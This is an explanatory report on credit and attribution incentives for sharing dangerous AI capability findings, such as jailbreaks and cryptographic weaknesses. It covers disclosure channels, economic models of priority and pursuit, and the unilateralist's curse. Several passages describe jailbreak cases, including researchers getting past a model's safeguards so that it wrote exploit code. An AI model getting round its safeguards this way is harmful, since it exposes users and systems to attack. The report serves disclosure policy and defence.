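# Credit and attribution incentives for sharing dangerous AI capability findings between developers

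## What a dangerous capability finding is, and who gains when it is shared

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something seriously harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack or a weapon, or that the safeguards meant to prevent this do not work. The term also covers a hazardous discovery that researchers make with a model. The finder is whoever first has this evidence, which could be a developer (a company that trains and releases AI models), one of its rivals, a government tester, a university group or someone working alone. The finder has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. A warning gives other people time to fix the problem, or to prepare for it if nobody can fix it. But attackers may learn something from the warning, competitors may respond by moving faster, and the finder may get little in return.

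### Three kinds of finding

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in areas such as cyberattack or weapons. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished it from a test of whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it acts against its makers' intentions. The developer is often the first to learn of a dangerous capability because its staff have deeper access to the model than outsiders do. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*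 (2026).

Other findings concern a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by reach. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that are probably harmless and blocked only as a precaution, a narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's draft severity scale also covers how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could obtain the technique.

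The scale came out of a dispute over a June 2026 finding by Amazon researchers. They got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which was assessing a flaw in its own product, found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the gain to an attacker was small.

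A hazardous discovery differs again because the model worked as intended and needs no repair. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet security relies on, using models they had not yet released (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Those who run the affected systems must replace the cryptography, which is slow. The two companies are hurrying to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. Anthropic had published an earlier set of results openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication gave criminals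 little they could use.

### Who is involved, and where a finding can go

Besides the finder, the parties include the affected developer, whose model has the capability or flaw, and rival developers, whose models may have it too. Defenders are the people responsible for stopping attacks, from system administrators to makers of security products. Attackers want the same information so they can carry out attacks. Governments can pass on warnings, run tests of their own or order a company to act.

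An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. Shevlane and colleagues listed the materials from dangerous-capability testing that could do harm in the wrong hands: the results, the test datasets, the techniques for drawing out a capability, and models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous for study. Even a result alone can be enough to do harm, and they recalled the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They also worried that competitors might learn from a rival's results that they are falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. A rival's decision to speed up its own research after learning of a finding is called pursuit.

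The finder has five routes, and the first is to stay silent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives ordinary reasons for doing nothing, such as being busy or finding the flaw in somebody else's code. Other finders keep quiet on purpose, hoping that attackers will never notice the flaw. This plan is weak because someone else may find the flaw independently, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* points out.

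A finder may report privately to one developer through a vulnerability disclosure programme, an open channel which has stated rules but may not pay, or through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, written for people who find flaws in open-source software, advises reading the terms first. A good policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test and report in good faith. Some programmes impose a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids finders to reveal what they reported.

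The finder can also reach every affected developer through a coordinator. This is the fullest form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected parties first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Until then, everyone who knows about the finding agrees to keep it secret, which is called an embargo. A clearinghouse is an independent body that regularly takes in reports, tells all affected parties and manages the embargo. It needs to know who is affected, which can be unclear in AI. CERT/CC once handled a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It had no obvious party to notify, since the inventors of the method do not run the products that use it.

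Governments have powers that no coordinator has, so reporting a finding to one adds options for responding to it. The last route is publication, which can be more or less detailed. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes full disclosure, which usually includes working attack code, from limited disclosure, which tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds details that would help an attacker.

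The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange some safety information. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities, which do not correspond one to one with the routes above. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, generally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it.

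If criminals use a jailbreak, the model's developer blocks it (response), notifies the regulator (reporting) and tells other developers what to look for (sharing). A jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited may call only for sharing. The Forum warns that companies will share less with their peers if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The argument is plausible, though it comes from the companies that would have to report.

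### What credit consists of

Credit is any benefit a finder gets from being known as the source of a finding, and it includes quite different kinds of reward. Acknowledgement may be only a line of thanks in a security notice. Priority is recognition for being first, which a finder can lose if someone else publishes sooner. Authorship gives a researcher a paper that others can cite. A bounty is money. In mid-2025 Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in certain high-risk areas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Credit can also help a finder's career, and CERT/CC has seen organisations hire the people who reported flaws to them.

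Companies also gain credit, and one announcement can build a reputation both for safety and for powerful models. A government could read OpenAI's statement about Astra as caution, while an investor could read it as a sign of a very strong model. Axios put the statement in the context of the run-up to the company's stock-market listing, when OpenAI had to satisfy both audiences.

Bounties, authorship and priority all depend on attribution, the public or private record of who found what and when. A developer can pay a bounty based on a record that stays private, but authorship needs a public one. A finder can keep priority through an embargo if a dated private record exists and is eventually made public, but may lose it under an NDA with no end date. Two programmes that both "give credit" can therefore offer a finder very different things, and an academic and a freelance tester will rank them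 differently.

Some finders don't want credit. OpenSSF's guidance includes a borrowed list of motives for security research: protecting people, solving a puzzle, prestige, profit, and protest or patriotism. The first two could still motivate someone who stays completely anonymous. The list doesn't show how common each motive is.

### One jailbreak, four companies

Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on the models of four companies, A, B, C and D. This is plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

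If she stays silent, she spends no time or money and gains nothing. All four models stay vulnerable, at least until a company or an attacker makes the same discovery.

If she reports to company A alone, A can probably fix its model, and she may earn a bounty, but the other three hear nothing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, observed that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder must contact each affected company herself. If she has signed A's NDA, it may be unclear whether she is allowed to. Reporting to all four means filling in four forms under four sets of rules, perhaps without getting an answer. When Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, the only reply was automatic. Fixing the flaw at some companies but not others is also dangerous. *Guidelines and Practices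 for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, warns that one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products.

If she uses a coordinator, she submits the finding once, and all four companies learn of the flaw together under a single embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also have the coordinator grade the finding, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and help her publish under her own name afterwards. But she has to wait for the slowest of the four companies. The flaw is also harder to keep secret, because in CERT/CC's experience leaks become more likely with every additional party and with a longer embargo.

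Officials could also warn all four companies, but the researcher cannot control what else those officials do. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report and placed export controls on the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, whom Anthropic could not reliably identify in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In the four-company case, one company could bear the whole penalty for a weakness all four share, only because the researcher demonstrated it on that company's model.

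Publishing a finding reveals it to everyone at once, including attackers, before any company has a fix. The finder gets credit for being first but forgoes the bounty. She may also put herself at risk, since probing a model for harmful output breaches developers' usage policies. FIRST lists the desire for fame as one reason finders publish early, along with unresponsive vendors and having too many vendors for one person to handle. Publishing only limited details would preserve most of the credit and give attackers less information, though they would still learn that a method exists.

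Receiving a finding has drawbacks for a company, even when it arrives in time to act on. Anthropic's fix blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk might later help people who sue for negligence, which gives a company a reason not to answer a report.

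| Party | What it can gain | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Some mix of money, thanks, priority and job offers | Time, control over publication, legal safety, priority if someone else publishes first |
| A company she tells | The chance to fix its model before an attack | Repair costs, annoyed customers, reputation, a record useful to plaintiffs |
| A company she does not tell | Nothing until word reaches it | Safety, most of all once a rival's fix or a publication reveals the flaw |
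| A rival without the flaw | A free lesson and a sales argument | Public trust in AI products generally |
| Defenders and the public | Fewer attacks, more time to prepare | Protection, if details leak before the fix |
| Attackers | A working method, if it leaks | That method, once the companies fix their models |
| Government | Early warning | Credibility, if it overreacts or does nothing |

### Benefits to others, costs to the finder

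Most of the gains in the table go to people other than the researcher, who has spent her time and taken her legal risk before anyone else acts. Let *r* be the finder's reward, *k* her burden, *b* the benefit to everyone else and *h* the harm done through attackers or pursuit. A self-interested finder shares when *r* > *k*, but sharing does good on balance when *b* − *h* > *k*. If *r* is too small, useful warnings never arrive. If *r* is large while *h* is larger than *b*, credit encourages finders to share information that would be better kept private, and raising the reward makes matters worse. Since *b* and *h* depend on the route used to share a finding, a reward can also lead a finder to choose the wrong one, because publication is both the quickest way to establish priority and the route most likely to help attackers.

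Companies that hold findings weigh the same gains and losses, but they also have to consider competition. The Frontier Model Forum's brief concedes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. But *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, argues that some safety information is in every developer's interest to share. It compares this to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, since an accident hurts the whole industry. Rivals do sometimes cooperate this way, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). The argument is stronger for a jailbreak that works on four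 companies' models than for an unreleased model's evaluation results, which also show competitors how strong the model is.

No single kind of evidence settles how far credit closes the gap. Formal models predict what finders would do if they cared only about certain rewards. They show which assumption a conclusion depends on, but not whether real people fit that assumption. Surveys and interviews collect the reasons people give, mostly from people who already report flaws. Field experiments, and sudden changes in what a programme pays, can show that a reward caused a change in behaviour, at least for the people and flaws studied. Disclosure records in software security link deadlines and embargoes to later fixes and attacks, but they omit whatever nobody disclosed. CERT/CC notes that data on the results of nondisclosure are hard to find for that reason.

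Biology offers a few cases with comparable stakes, though each is unusual in some way. They include disputes over benefit sharing, in which a contract gives the suppliers of data or samples a share in what others make from them. Reviews of AI reporting channels establish what the rules offer someone who reports a finding, but less often what happened to people who relied on those rules. The most direct evidence is what developers have told one another and their governments, but most of it becomes public only when one of the parties announces it.

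## Models of researchers who share for credit

In academic science, whoever publishes a discovery first gets all the credit for it, a convention called the priority rule. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about the rule in 1957 and quoted the French scientist François Arago's remark that priority may depend on days, hours or even minutes. Scientists worried about priority before scientific journals existed. When Galileo saw in 1610 that Saturn looked like three stars, he announced it as an anagram, which established his claim without helping his rivals.

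The rule gives researchers a reason to publish quickly and a reason to wait, a tension that the economists Dasgupta and David described in 1994. Publishing quickly secures a claim, but publishing partial results from an unfinished project helps competitors finish it first. Someone testing an AI model can face the same choice if she has a jailbreak that works on one topic and suspects that a few more weeks would give her a universal one.

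### The case for a contract

Strevens (2015) argued in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* that the priority rule strongly discourages sharing before a discovery is complete. On this view, researchers face a prisoner's dilemma in which they would all be better off if everyone shared, but each gains by keeping their own work secret. In Strevens's model, a project can fail, and sharing raises the chance that somebody will finish it, which increases the total credit researchers can expect. Self-interested researchers would therefore sign a contract to share everything, provided someone enforced it.

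The contract covers everything because a contract to exchange equal amounts of information, though it sounds fairer, would require the parties to agree on what counts as an equal amount. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an essay that applies these models to AI developers, reports that Strevens thought such terms too burdensome to be practical.

### A race with two stages

Others have argued that credit can motivate researchers to share without a contract, if they also get it for partial results. Suppose two groups are competing to finish a two-stage project and one has just solved stage one. Stage one is worth credit *c* and stage two is worth 1. If the group publishes, it collects *c*, its rival catches up at once, and each has an even chance of solving stage two first. The group's expected credit is *c* + 0.5.

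If the group withholds its result, it can start stage two while its rival is still stuck on stage one. Say it wins both stages with probability *w* and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected credit is *w*(1 + *c*), so it should publish only if

*c* > (*w* − 0.5) / (1 − *w*).

When *w* is 0.6, stage one has to be worth only a quarter as much credit as stage two. At 0.8 it has to be worth 1.5 times as much, and at 0.9 four times as much. Credit for partial results works well when the head start is small, but the amount needed rises steeply as the head start grows.

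In the example, a group that withholds and loses gets nothing. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016), the long version of a 2014 conference paper, lets such a group keep competing for the later stages. Its model allows any number of researchers, who may differ in ability and take a random amount of time on each task. Researchers choose how long to wait before sharing a solution, and the first to share one publicly gets a reward fixed in advance.

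In the simplest case, two equally able researchers face two tasks, and the second takes twice as long on average as the first. The first task carries a reward of *c* and the second a reward of 1. A researcher who secretly solves the first task has a one-in-three chance of finishing the second before her rival finishes the first, which earns her both rewards. Otherwise the rival claims the first reward and they compete evenly for the second. Her expected reward is therefore (1 + *c*)/3 + 1/3 if she withholds her solution and *c* + 0.5 if she shares it, so sharing is better whenever *c* is above 0.25.

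Their general result is that rewards proportional to difficulty are enough to make immediate sharing an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to withhold. When the tasks must be done in order, rewards for the earlier ones can be somewhat smaller, depending on the strongest researcher's share of the group's combined ability. With two equally able researchers, early tasks need at least half the proportional reward, but the minimum rises to 90% if one researcher has 90% of the ability.

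This qualifies the lesson about large head starts. A head start is large when the solved stage was hard and the remaining one is easy, and proportional credit gives stage one the most credit in those cases. Suppose stage one takes three times as long as stage two. A group that keeps its solution secret then has a 75% chance of finishing before an equally able rival catches up. Banerjee and colleagues' condition requires *c* to be at least 1.5 to prevent such secrecy, and proportional credit would set it at 3.

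Heesen worked through the same case with 16 points of credit for each stage. If both scientists publish, each can expect 16 points in total. If only one withholds, that scientist can expect 17 and the other 15. So both withhold, each still expects 16, and the project takes longer. But a stronger competitor doesn't always gain from secrecy. When the two stages are equally hard, a scientist three times as fast as her rival can expect 24 points by publishing stage one and 23.25 by withholding it.

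Heesen proved that under proportional credit, the only stable behaviour among researchers who maximise credit is for everyone to publish immediately. This holds for any number of stages and scientists, however fast each scientist works, and whether or not they can tell when a rival has secretly solved a stage. An earlier model by Boyer (2014) covered only two equally productive scientists and equally hard stages. In Heesen's model, even less calculating researchers, who occasionally try a different strategy and keep it if it earns more credit, end up sharing nearly all the time.

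In most of these models the total credit is fixed, so one competitor's gain is another's loss. Heesen reports that Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015) argued for counting credit per unit of time instead. On that measure, sharing benefits all competitors to some extent, because the project finishes sooner and they can move on. Heesen's theorems hold on either measure.

### Where credit falls short

Heesen and Strevens disagree partly about material that rarely makes a paper on its own, such as raw data and details of method. Strevens objected that rewarding publications doesn't encourage scientists to share it. Heesen replied that scientists don't share such material very reliably, and that if others want it they should give credit for it. AI testing produces a lot of similar material, such as failed attempts and techniques that work only some of the time. Another developer might find these useful,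 but under the usual rules a tester gets little credit for writing them up.

Proportional credit is also a strong assumption. Heesen concedes that scientific rewards tend to follow a result's social value rather than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the last stage may get an outsized share. Banerjee and colleagues show that in the extreme case where only the last task is rewarded, every researcher does best by not sharing. On a long project with equally able researchers, the resulting delay can grow in proportion to the number of people duplicating one another's work. A bug bounty that paid for universal jailbreaks but not for narrower ones found along the way would give testers the same reason to hold back the narrower ones.

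The models also leave out most of what a company gains from research. A university group mainly wants recognition, but a company can sell what it learns or use it to get ahead of rivals. LSE's *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), a notice of a paper by Bright and Heesen, describes commercial research as distinct from academic research and often inferior as a source of knowledge. "Communist" here refers to Merton's norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. A theorem about researchers motivated by recognition is weak evidence about a developer's staff, because their employer may decide what they can publish.

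A dispute in September 2026 shows what researchers have to fear if they wait to publish. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented a system with a pattern of repeated DNA like that of CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years but had not published its findings, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

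Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Others may have been close too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, as saying that "many of us know about these systems".

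The Copenhagen team's four years of unpublished research gave it little protection under the priority rule, whether or not that work influenced Claude. Nobody has shown that the enzyme system is dangerous, so the episode is relevant only to the fear of losing priority. Researchers who worry about the same thing happening to them may publish sooner, or tell a developer's model less about their work. If an enzyme is harmless, publishing sooner is probably good for everyone else.

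### When the result is dangerous

All these models treat faster research as better research. Credit depends on who was first and perhaps on how hard the work was, but not on what others could do with the result. A group that has solved stage one of a dangerous project still gets *c* + 0.5 for publishing its solution. A group that stays silent for safety gives up that credit, and its silence achieves nothing if the rival publishes a month later.

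Taking credit away would not remove the problem, because people who care only about the common good can still misjudge a risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take some action alone, such as releasing a secret. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is really harmful, it takes only one person who is too optimistic for it to happen. If each of *n* people errs this way with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of release is

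1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose ten people hold a dangerous finding and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty holders it is 64%. This is the unilateralist's curse, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overpaid. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noting that all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

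Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that the benefit of undermining that secrecy outweighed the harm of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were wrong.

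The curse is worst for findings that are only moderately harmful. If the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, a finding with four holders is about as likely to be released as not. If the harm is three times the typical error, the chance of release is only about 1%, even with ten holders. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst hazards, but only if people judge them as accurately as ordinary ones, and there is little reason to expect that for a capability nobody has seen before.

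The 40% figure also depends on the ten holders making mistakes independently, but they may have read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories and asked the same experts. If their judgements always coincided, the risk would be 5% however many holders there were. If they all judged alike on half of all findings and independently on the rest, it would be about 23%.

Shared errors, however, make consultation less useful. A majority vote among the ten would almost never approve a harmful release if their errors were independent, but if their errors were fully shared, the vote would go wrong as often as one person deciding alone.

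Competition for credit may also raise *p* itself as the number of holders grows, because a holder who suspects that nine other people have the same result has more reason to hurry. If *p* went from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes would go from 40% to 65%. Bostrom and colleagues left self-interest out of their model, but they observed that science now awards honours and prizes for originality and precedence, and thought this might have weakened an older reluctance to act alone.

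"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that when several people can each take an action alone, each should become less willing to do so. One way to follow this principle is to defer to a vote or an existing institution. Another is for each person to assume that everyone else has judged the action harmful, and to act only if it still looks worthwhile. In the paper's calculations, someone who is the only person able to act can go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people can act, each should require an estimate as large as the typical error. They could also compare their reasoning before deciding, but with a dangerous finding that may mean telling more people about it.

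### Keeping quiet by mistake

Secrecy can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block something good. If a useful warning needs the consent of ten companies, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance nobody gets the warning. An embargo that any participant could extend indefinitely would carry this risk.

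History offers some support for people who refused to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so on a simple reading the principle of conformity would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes their discussion of such cases as a concession that the historical record does not support conformity. This slightly overstates the position of Bostrom and colleagues, who wrote that the record is unclear. They add that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did good.

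Whether it is worse to wrongly share a finding or wrongly withhold it depends largely on how many people can release it. When many can, as with a jailbreak that hundreds of hobbyists might discover, the main danger is that a harmful finding gets out. A useful warning will still be given even if a few people are too cautious, because someone else will give it. But a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may be known only to its developer, and if the developer wrongly stays silent, no one else can correct the mistake.

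## Models of rival developers, and when a warning speeds up a competitor

A developer that publishes a dangerous capability finding also gives its rivals a clue about how advanced its research is. Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that rivals would respond by cutting safety work. They explained that the clue is hard to remove because dangerous capabilities tend to come with general ability, so a model that does well on a cyberattack test is probably strong at other things too. Pre-release results could also alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush out their own. The researchers tentatively proposed that developers promptly tell one another when a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes an agreed threshold. The threshold would be high, to keep details private, and developers would share more at release.

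Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, worked out what a rival would do if a warning contained only proof of a hazard. Rivals would still learn from it that the developer has passed the threshold.

### What a rival can infer

In Ding's model, a developer tests its own system and may find verifiable evidence of a hazard, which it can publish or withhold but cannot fake. The developer knows whether its research is advanced, but its rival does not. If the developer publishes, defenders act on the warning, for instance by patching vulnerable software, and an accident becomes less likely. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies.

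Suppose the rival gains *V* from speeding up if the developer is advanced and *v* if it is not. *V* is larger because there is a lead to catch up with in a market that is still open. Speeding up costs *c*, and once the hazard is confirmed, the rival also expects to lose *h* from the added danger of rushing. If the rival thinks the developer is advanced with probability *m*, its expected gain from speeding up after a warning is

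*v* + *m*(*V* − *v*) − *c* − *h*.

This is positive when *m* is above the pursuit threshold

*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*) / (*V* − *v*).

In Ding's example, *V* is 10, *v* is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so *u* is 0.6. The rival speeds up if it thinks the developer is more than 60% likely to be advanced.

A warning therefore makes rushing less attractive to the rival by confirming a danger, but it also encourages rushing by suggesting that the developer who sent it has made progress, since advanced developers find hazards more often. In the example, 70% of developers that find a hazard are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't. Since 70% is above the threshold, a rival that saw every finding would speed up each time.

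If hazards were equally common among advanced and less advanced developers, a warning would never cause pursuit in this model, because a rival would learn only the bad news from it. The worry therefore applies more to test results from unreleased models than to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

### Why advanced developers stay silent more often

A rival speeding up hurts an advanced developer more because it has a lead to lose. In the example, an advanced developer loses 3 if this happens, and a less advanced one loses 1. Publishing also takes effort, such as getting the evidence checked and removing sensitive details, and this effort is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. Let *b* be the developer's own return from warning and *x* the chance that the rival speeds up afterwards. An advanced developer warns if the effort is below *b* − 3*x*, and a less advanced one warns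 if it is below *b* − *x*.

When *b* is 4, *x* is about 0.61, so the two limits are 2.18 and 3.39. A developer with a publishing cost of 3 would warn if it were less advanced but stay silent if it were advanced, even with the same evidence.

The rival takes this into account. If it sped up after every warning, so few advanced developers would warn that speeding up would no longer pay. If it never did, advanced developers would warn as readily as others, 70% of warnings would come from them, and speeding up would pay after all. The stable outcome lies in between, where exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers and the rival is indifferent. That requires

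0.7(*b* − 3*x*) / [0.3(*b* − *x*)] = 0.6 / 0.4,

which gives *x* = *b*/6.6. Once *b* reaches 6.6, the rival always speeds up.

### What a larger reward does

Raising *b* makes more developers willing to warn, but it also makes the rival speed up more often in response. That deters just enough advanced developers to keep their share of warnings from rising above 60%. Until *b* reaches 6.6, doubling it doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one causes pursuit, so pursuit becomes four times as common. An official who looked only at the number and quality of warnings would see an improvement and miss the increase in pursuit.

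The return *b* combines the developer's own benefit from a lower risk of accident, worth 0.75 in the example, with any outside reward, such as credit, a subsidy, legal protection or publicity. Ding proves that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. A developer whose only gain is a lower accident risk would warn only if it expected the defenders' work to outweigh the effect of pursuit. With an outside reward, it may warn for the reward instead.

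In the example, a confirmed hazard carries a 10% risk of an accident. A public warning cuts this risk by 3 percentage points, but if the warning leads a rival to pursue the capability, that adds 4 points. Warnings therefore raise the expected risk when they lead to pursuit more than 75% of the time.

| | No outside reward | Safest reward | Larger reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reward | 0 | 1.725 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
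| Total private return *b* | 0.75 | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
| Advanced developers with a finding that warn | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other developers with a finding that warn | 5.3% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Chance of pursuit after a warning | 11.4% | 37.5% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A return of 4 still lowers the risk, though less than a smaller reward would. The break-even point is 4.95, and a return of 7 raises the risk. The parameters are illustrative, not measurements of any company. They imply an overall accident risk of 3.6%, and the effects of the reward are tiny by comparison. The example shows that a reward can be too large, but not how large that would be in practice.

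It also suggests caution about compulsory publication. If every developer with evidence had to publish it, the rival would always speed up, and on these figures the accident risk would rise by 0.2 points.

Low rewards can also produce the opposite failure, in which nobody warns at all. If everyone expects the rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead, even less advanced developers may keep quiet. Ding thinks this silence would be fragile. Less advanced developers have more to gain by breaking it, so a rival that received an unexpected warning should guess that it came from one of them.

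### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the developer can also report to defenders confidentially, without the rival knowing. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the developer's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced developer can therefore give up 0.25 to avoid pursuit, which would lower its return by 3. It prefers the confidential report whenever the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

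That becomes the new chance of pursuit after a public warning, down from 60.6%. If it were any higher, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and the rival would gain nothing by responding to public warnings. About a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel. More developers report overall, and the share of advanced developers with a finding that report it rises from 18% to 31%. Accident risk now falls by 0.159 points instead of 0.024. Keeping the public route helps too, because the confidential channel alone would reduce the risk by only 0.125 points.

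These results assume that developers get the same outside reward whichever channel they use. If the 3.25 were credit that developers could earn only by publishing, a confidential report would return just 0.5, nobody would use the confidential channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.6%. A confidential reporting body would therefore need some way to give developers credit for reports that rivals cannot see.

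The channel must also be confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, recount that Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT in January 2003, claiming that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. A developer with the same fear would see little difference between the two channels.

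### How far the assumptions hold

Ding's model has one rival. Its main result still holds if the developer does not know how much it would cost the rival to speed up, although larger rewards then also raise the share of warnings that come from advanced developers. Adding more rivals could change the result more. A warning might prompt all of them to speed up at once, but each would gain less from catching up if the others did too. Some might already have the same finding and so learn less from the warning.

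The guarantee about unrewarded warnings depends on both companies suffering from the same accident. Ding acknowledges that it can fail if a warning protects the developer's own users while pursuit endangers other people. An attack that uses one company's chatbot may be closer to that case than to an industry-wide disaster.

Real warnings also tend to contain direct news about capabilities. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity, but Ding notes that whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule cannot be determined from public records. Giving defenders wider access to a model counts as pursuit only if the company also speeds up its research. The evidence that developers react to news of progress is better when no hazard is involved. Ding cites OpenAI's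 statement that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### When news of a lead calms a rival

If an advanced developer's lead were too large to overcome, the rival would gain less from chasing it than from chasing a less advanced developer. News of progress would then discourage the rival, giving advanced developers an extra reason to publish. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek found that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not revealed one.

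The size of the lead is central to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each must divide its effort between performance and safety. Only the winner uses the technology, but a disaster would harm both. When each state can see the other's capability, they are more tempted to cut corners on safety if the gap between them is narrow than if it is wide.

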